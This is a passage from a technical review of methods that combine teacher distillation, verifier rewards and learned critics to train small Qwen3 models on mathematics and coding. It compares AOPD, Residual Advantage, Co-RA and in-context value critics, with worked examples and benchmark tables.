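These results assume exact advantages and cover one step at a time. They don't account for skills that become useful only after practice. AOPD steers the student away from equations, which also gives it fewer chances to learn to solve them. A student with enough capacity might eventually do better with ordinary distillation, which causes a temporary loss but teaches the teacher's method.

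In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-4B-Instruct in mathematics and from Qwen3-8B in coding. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and the last two columns are coding benchmarks. KDRL adds distillation to GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | HMMT | HumanEval | MultiPL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 14.7 | 40.1 | 5.8 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| GRPO | 22.3 | 51.4 | 10.6 | 71.8 | 31.1 |
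| KDRL | 25.0 | 55.8 | 12.1 | 71.5 | 31.0 |
| Distillation, forward KL | 32.1 | 61.8 | 16.0 | 71.3 | 33.3 |
| Distillation, reverse KL | 32.6 | 61.0 | 14.2 | 68.3 | 33.2 |
| AOPD | 35.0 | 65.1 | 15.8 | 74.4 | 32.5 |

AOPD leads on three of the five benchmarks, by 2.4 to 3.3 points over the best distillation baseline on each, and trails slightly on HMMT and MultiPL-E. KDRL scored below plain distillation on all three competitions, so having both a verifier and a teacher isn't enough to beat plain distillation.

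The gains were larger when the teacher was the student itself with the correct solution in its prompt. Such a teacher can take steps that make sense only to someone who knows the answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 52.1% with AOPD, 41.7% with ordinary self-distillation and 30.6% with GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 35.0% with AOPD, 15.6% with self-distillation and 22.3% with GRPO. AOPD also raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a medical exam from 72.7% to 76.8%, while GRPO and self-distillation lowered it. On a 50-question biology test, however, AOPD lowered the same model's score from 36% to 32%, a difference of two questions, while self-distillation raised it to 44%. AOPD and the distillation baselines also used different sampling settings, which could account for part of the differences.

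### Residual Advantage

Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, replace the log-ratio with a plain difference in probability. They treat $d(a) = \pi_T(a \mid s) - \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a \mid s)$ as the reward for choosing token $a$, and subtract the average reward of the student's own choices:

$$A^d(s,a) = d(a) - \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(v \mid s)\,d(v).$$

The table works through a case with three tokens.

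| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Difference $d$ | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Residual advantage $A^d$ | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Log-ratio, teacher to student | −1.10 | 0 | +1.61 |
| Log-ratio minus its average under the student | −0.60 | +0.50 | +2.11 |

The average of $d$ under the student is $0.6\times(-0.4) + 0.1\times 0.4 = -0.2$, so each token's score is its difference plus 0.2. Both models assign token 2 the same probability, but it scores above zero because the student would otherwise usually choose token 1, which has a lower probability under the teacher than under the student. Token 2's score is also positive if the log-ratio is used instead of the difference and its average is subtracted.

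The main difference is in size, since residual advantages always lie between −0.5 and 2. If the teacher's probability for token 1 dropped to 0.00001 and token 3 took up the rest, token 1's log-ratio would fall to −11.0, but its residual advantage only to −0.3. Residual advantages are also small for tokens the student is nearly certain of. In a sample of 256 responses, tokens with a student probability of at least 0.9 made up 61% of the text but received less than 1% of the guidance, while the 12% of tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5 received 59%. With the centred log-ratio, half the guidance went to the 4% of tokens with a teacher probability below 0.0001.

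On average, an update pushes each token's logit by its student probability times $A^d$, so the logits of tokens 2 and 3 are both pushed by 0.06. As in ADPA, if a token's student probability is near zero, its logit barely changes, however strongly the teacher favours it. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) reports the same limitation in ordinary on-policy distillation.

The teacher's scores then join those of a verifier. If $A^V$ is the verifier's advantage for the whole response, each token gets

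$$A_t = A^V + \lambda\,(A^d_t - \bar A^d),$$

where $\bar A^d$ is the average over the response and $\lambda$ is 10. Suppose a correct response has $A^V = 1$ and three tokens with residual advantages of −0.02, 0 and 0.05. Their average is 0.01, so the tokens get 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4, which average to 1. The verifier thus fixes the average credit of a response and the teacher only redistributes it. On a single token, the teacher can still outweigh the verifier. Token 3 from the table would get about +6 from the teacher in a long response whose other scores are near zero.

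Residual Advantage is relative to the student in a narrower sense than AOPD. It compares each token with the student's own alternatives, but it rewards agreement with the teacher at that position, regardless of whether the student can finish the approach that token starts. In the word problem, the equation would score +0.96 and trying numbers would score −0.24. Only the verifier can correct this preference for the equation, and only after the student has tried the equation and failed.

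If the teacher is exactly the KL-penalised optimum with the student as reference, the log-ratio is in theory the better score, because the residual then distorts the advantages. Chen and Pang point out that a separately trained, larger model may not be such an optimum.

### Twenty-four comparisons

Chen and Pang added the teacher's scores to GRPO and to REINFORCE++, a similar algorithm that normalises rewards over a whole batch and needs only one response per prompt. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were two smaller Qwen3 models. The table gives average accuracy over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and, in brackets, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Each trained student's result is the average of three training runs.

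| Method | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation without a verifier | 27.45 (41.30) | 34.61 (49.18) |
| REINFORCE++ | 25.67 (39.44) | 33.86 (46.69) |
| REINFORCE++ with Residual Advantage | 29.25 (45.20) | 37.12 (53.02) |
| REINFORCE++ with an adapted teacher | 30.70 (46.38) | 38.39 (50.78) |
| GRPO | 27.49 (40.40) | 35.83 (48.02) |
| GRPO with Residual Advantage | 29.86 (44.75) | 37.57 (51.91) |
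| GRPO with an adapted teacher | 31.09 (44.29) | 38.60 (53.00) |
| Teacher | 43.95 (59.25) | 43.95 (59.25) |

Residual Advantage improved on its base algorithm in all 24 comparisons, which cover two students, two algorithms, three benchmarks and two measures. Mean accuracy rose by 1.7 to 3.6 points. The 24 results come from only four pairs of set-ups, so they are not fully independent. All the models are small, and all the tests are in mathematics.

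With REINFORCE++ and the smaller student, accuracy fell from 29.25% to 27.16% when Chen and Pang did not subtract the student's average, and to 28.71% without centring over the response. The best version with log-ratios reached 28.04%, even with both subtractions and a limit on extreme values. Accuracy fell by about 2 points when they also trained the student directly on the teacher's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed.

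The benefit also lasted when the student had many attempts. The student's lead over the untrained model in problems solved at least once grew from 13.4 points with eight attempts to 16.9 with 512. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, the trained students' lead vanished with more attempts, but that study used different students and had no verifier.

The adapted teacher comes from a variant called Co-RA. After each batch, Co-RA trains a small set of parameters added to the teacher on the student's responses, weighted by the verifier's advantages, so the teacher learns which continuations worked for this student. The student's accuracy rose by another 1.0 to 1.5 points, although the share of problems solved at least once fell in two of the four set-ups. The adapted teachers were 0.8 to 2.3 points less accurate at solving problems than the original but guided the student better,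 as one would expect if useful guidance depends on how the student continues.

### Values from the student's other attempts

A critic can estimate the student's advantages without a teacher by computing the change in predicted success, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, but ordinary PPO critics are too inaccurate for this.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the critic and gives it more context. The critic's prompt contains up to 31 other attempts by the same student at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. These attempts show the likely answer, how often the student succeeds and which approaches lead it to wrong answers. The critic learns to predict the outcome of the current attempt from every prefix. It is used only during training, so the student never needs the other attempts when answering.

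The prompt must not contain the attempt that the critic is scoring. If it did, the critic would predict the outcome from the first token, every difference in value would be zero, and no token would receive credit. In a test of this, the critic's training error fell to zero and its predictions became useless.

Manvi and colleagues checked the critics' value estimates by having the student finish each of several prefixes eight times. In the middle third of a solution, the squared error was 0.29 for an ordinary critic and 0.12 for the new one. Always predicting a 50% chance of success would give an error of at most 0.25, so the ordinary critic was less accurate there than that constant prediction.

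They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with PPO on 1,024 responses. PPO has a setting that determines how much a token's credit depends on the final reward. When the setting is near 1, a token's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the predicted value, and when it is 0, the advantage is the change in predicted value over one step.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 |
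| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 |
| Ordinary critic, mostly final reward | 17.29 | 78.90 |
| In-context critic, mostly final reward | 16.56 | 79.75 |
| Ordinary critic, one-step credit | 11.46 | 71.50 |
| In-context critic, one-step credit | 29.27 | 84.65 |

The better critic made little difference when credit came mostly from the final reward. With one-step credit, switching to it moved the model from worst to best among those trained.

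One-step credit ignores everything that happens after a token, so the token's score must already include the expected effect of the later tokens the student will write. The in-context critic comes close to this because it predicts the student's success fairly accurately, while an ordinary critic predicts the same quantity poorly. Direct-OPD uses a teacher's log-ratio as one-step credit, which may mislead the student even if it is accurate for the teacher.

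The comparison with GRPO favours the new method because the new method's critic had already trained on a large set of recorded attempts and received dozens more as input for each problem. The comparison with the ordinary critic is fairer because that critic trained on the same recorded attempts. The new method's critic also stayed fixed while the student trained on one small batch of responses. In a longer run, its values would describe an earlier version of the student, and updating them would require new groups of attempts and a model that can process dozens of long solutions at once.
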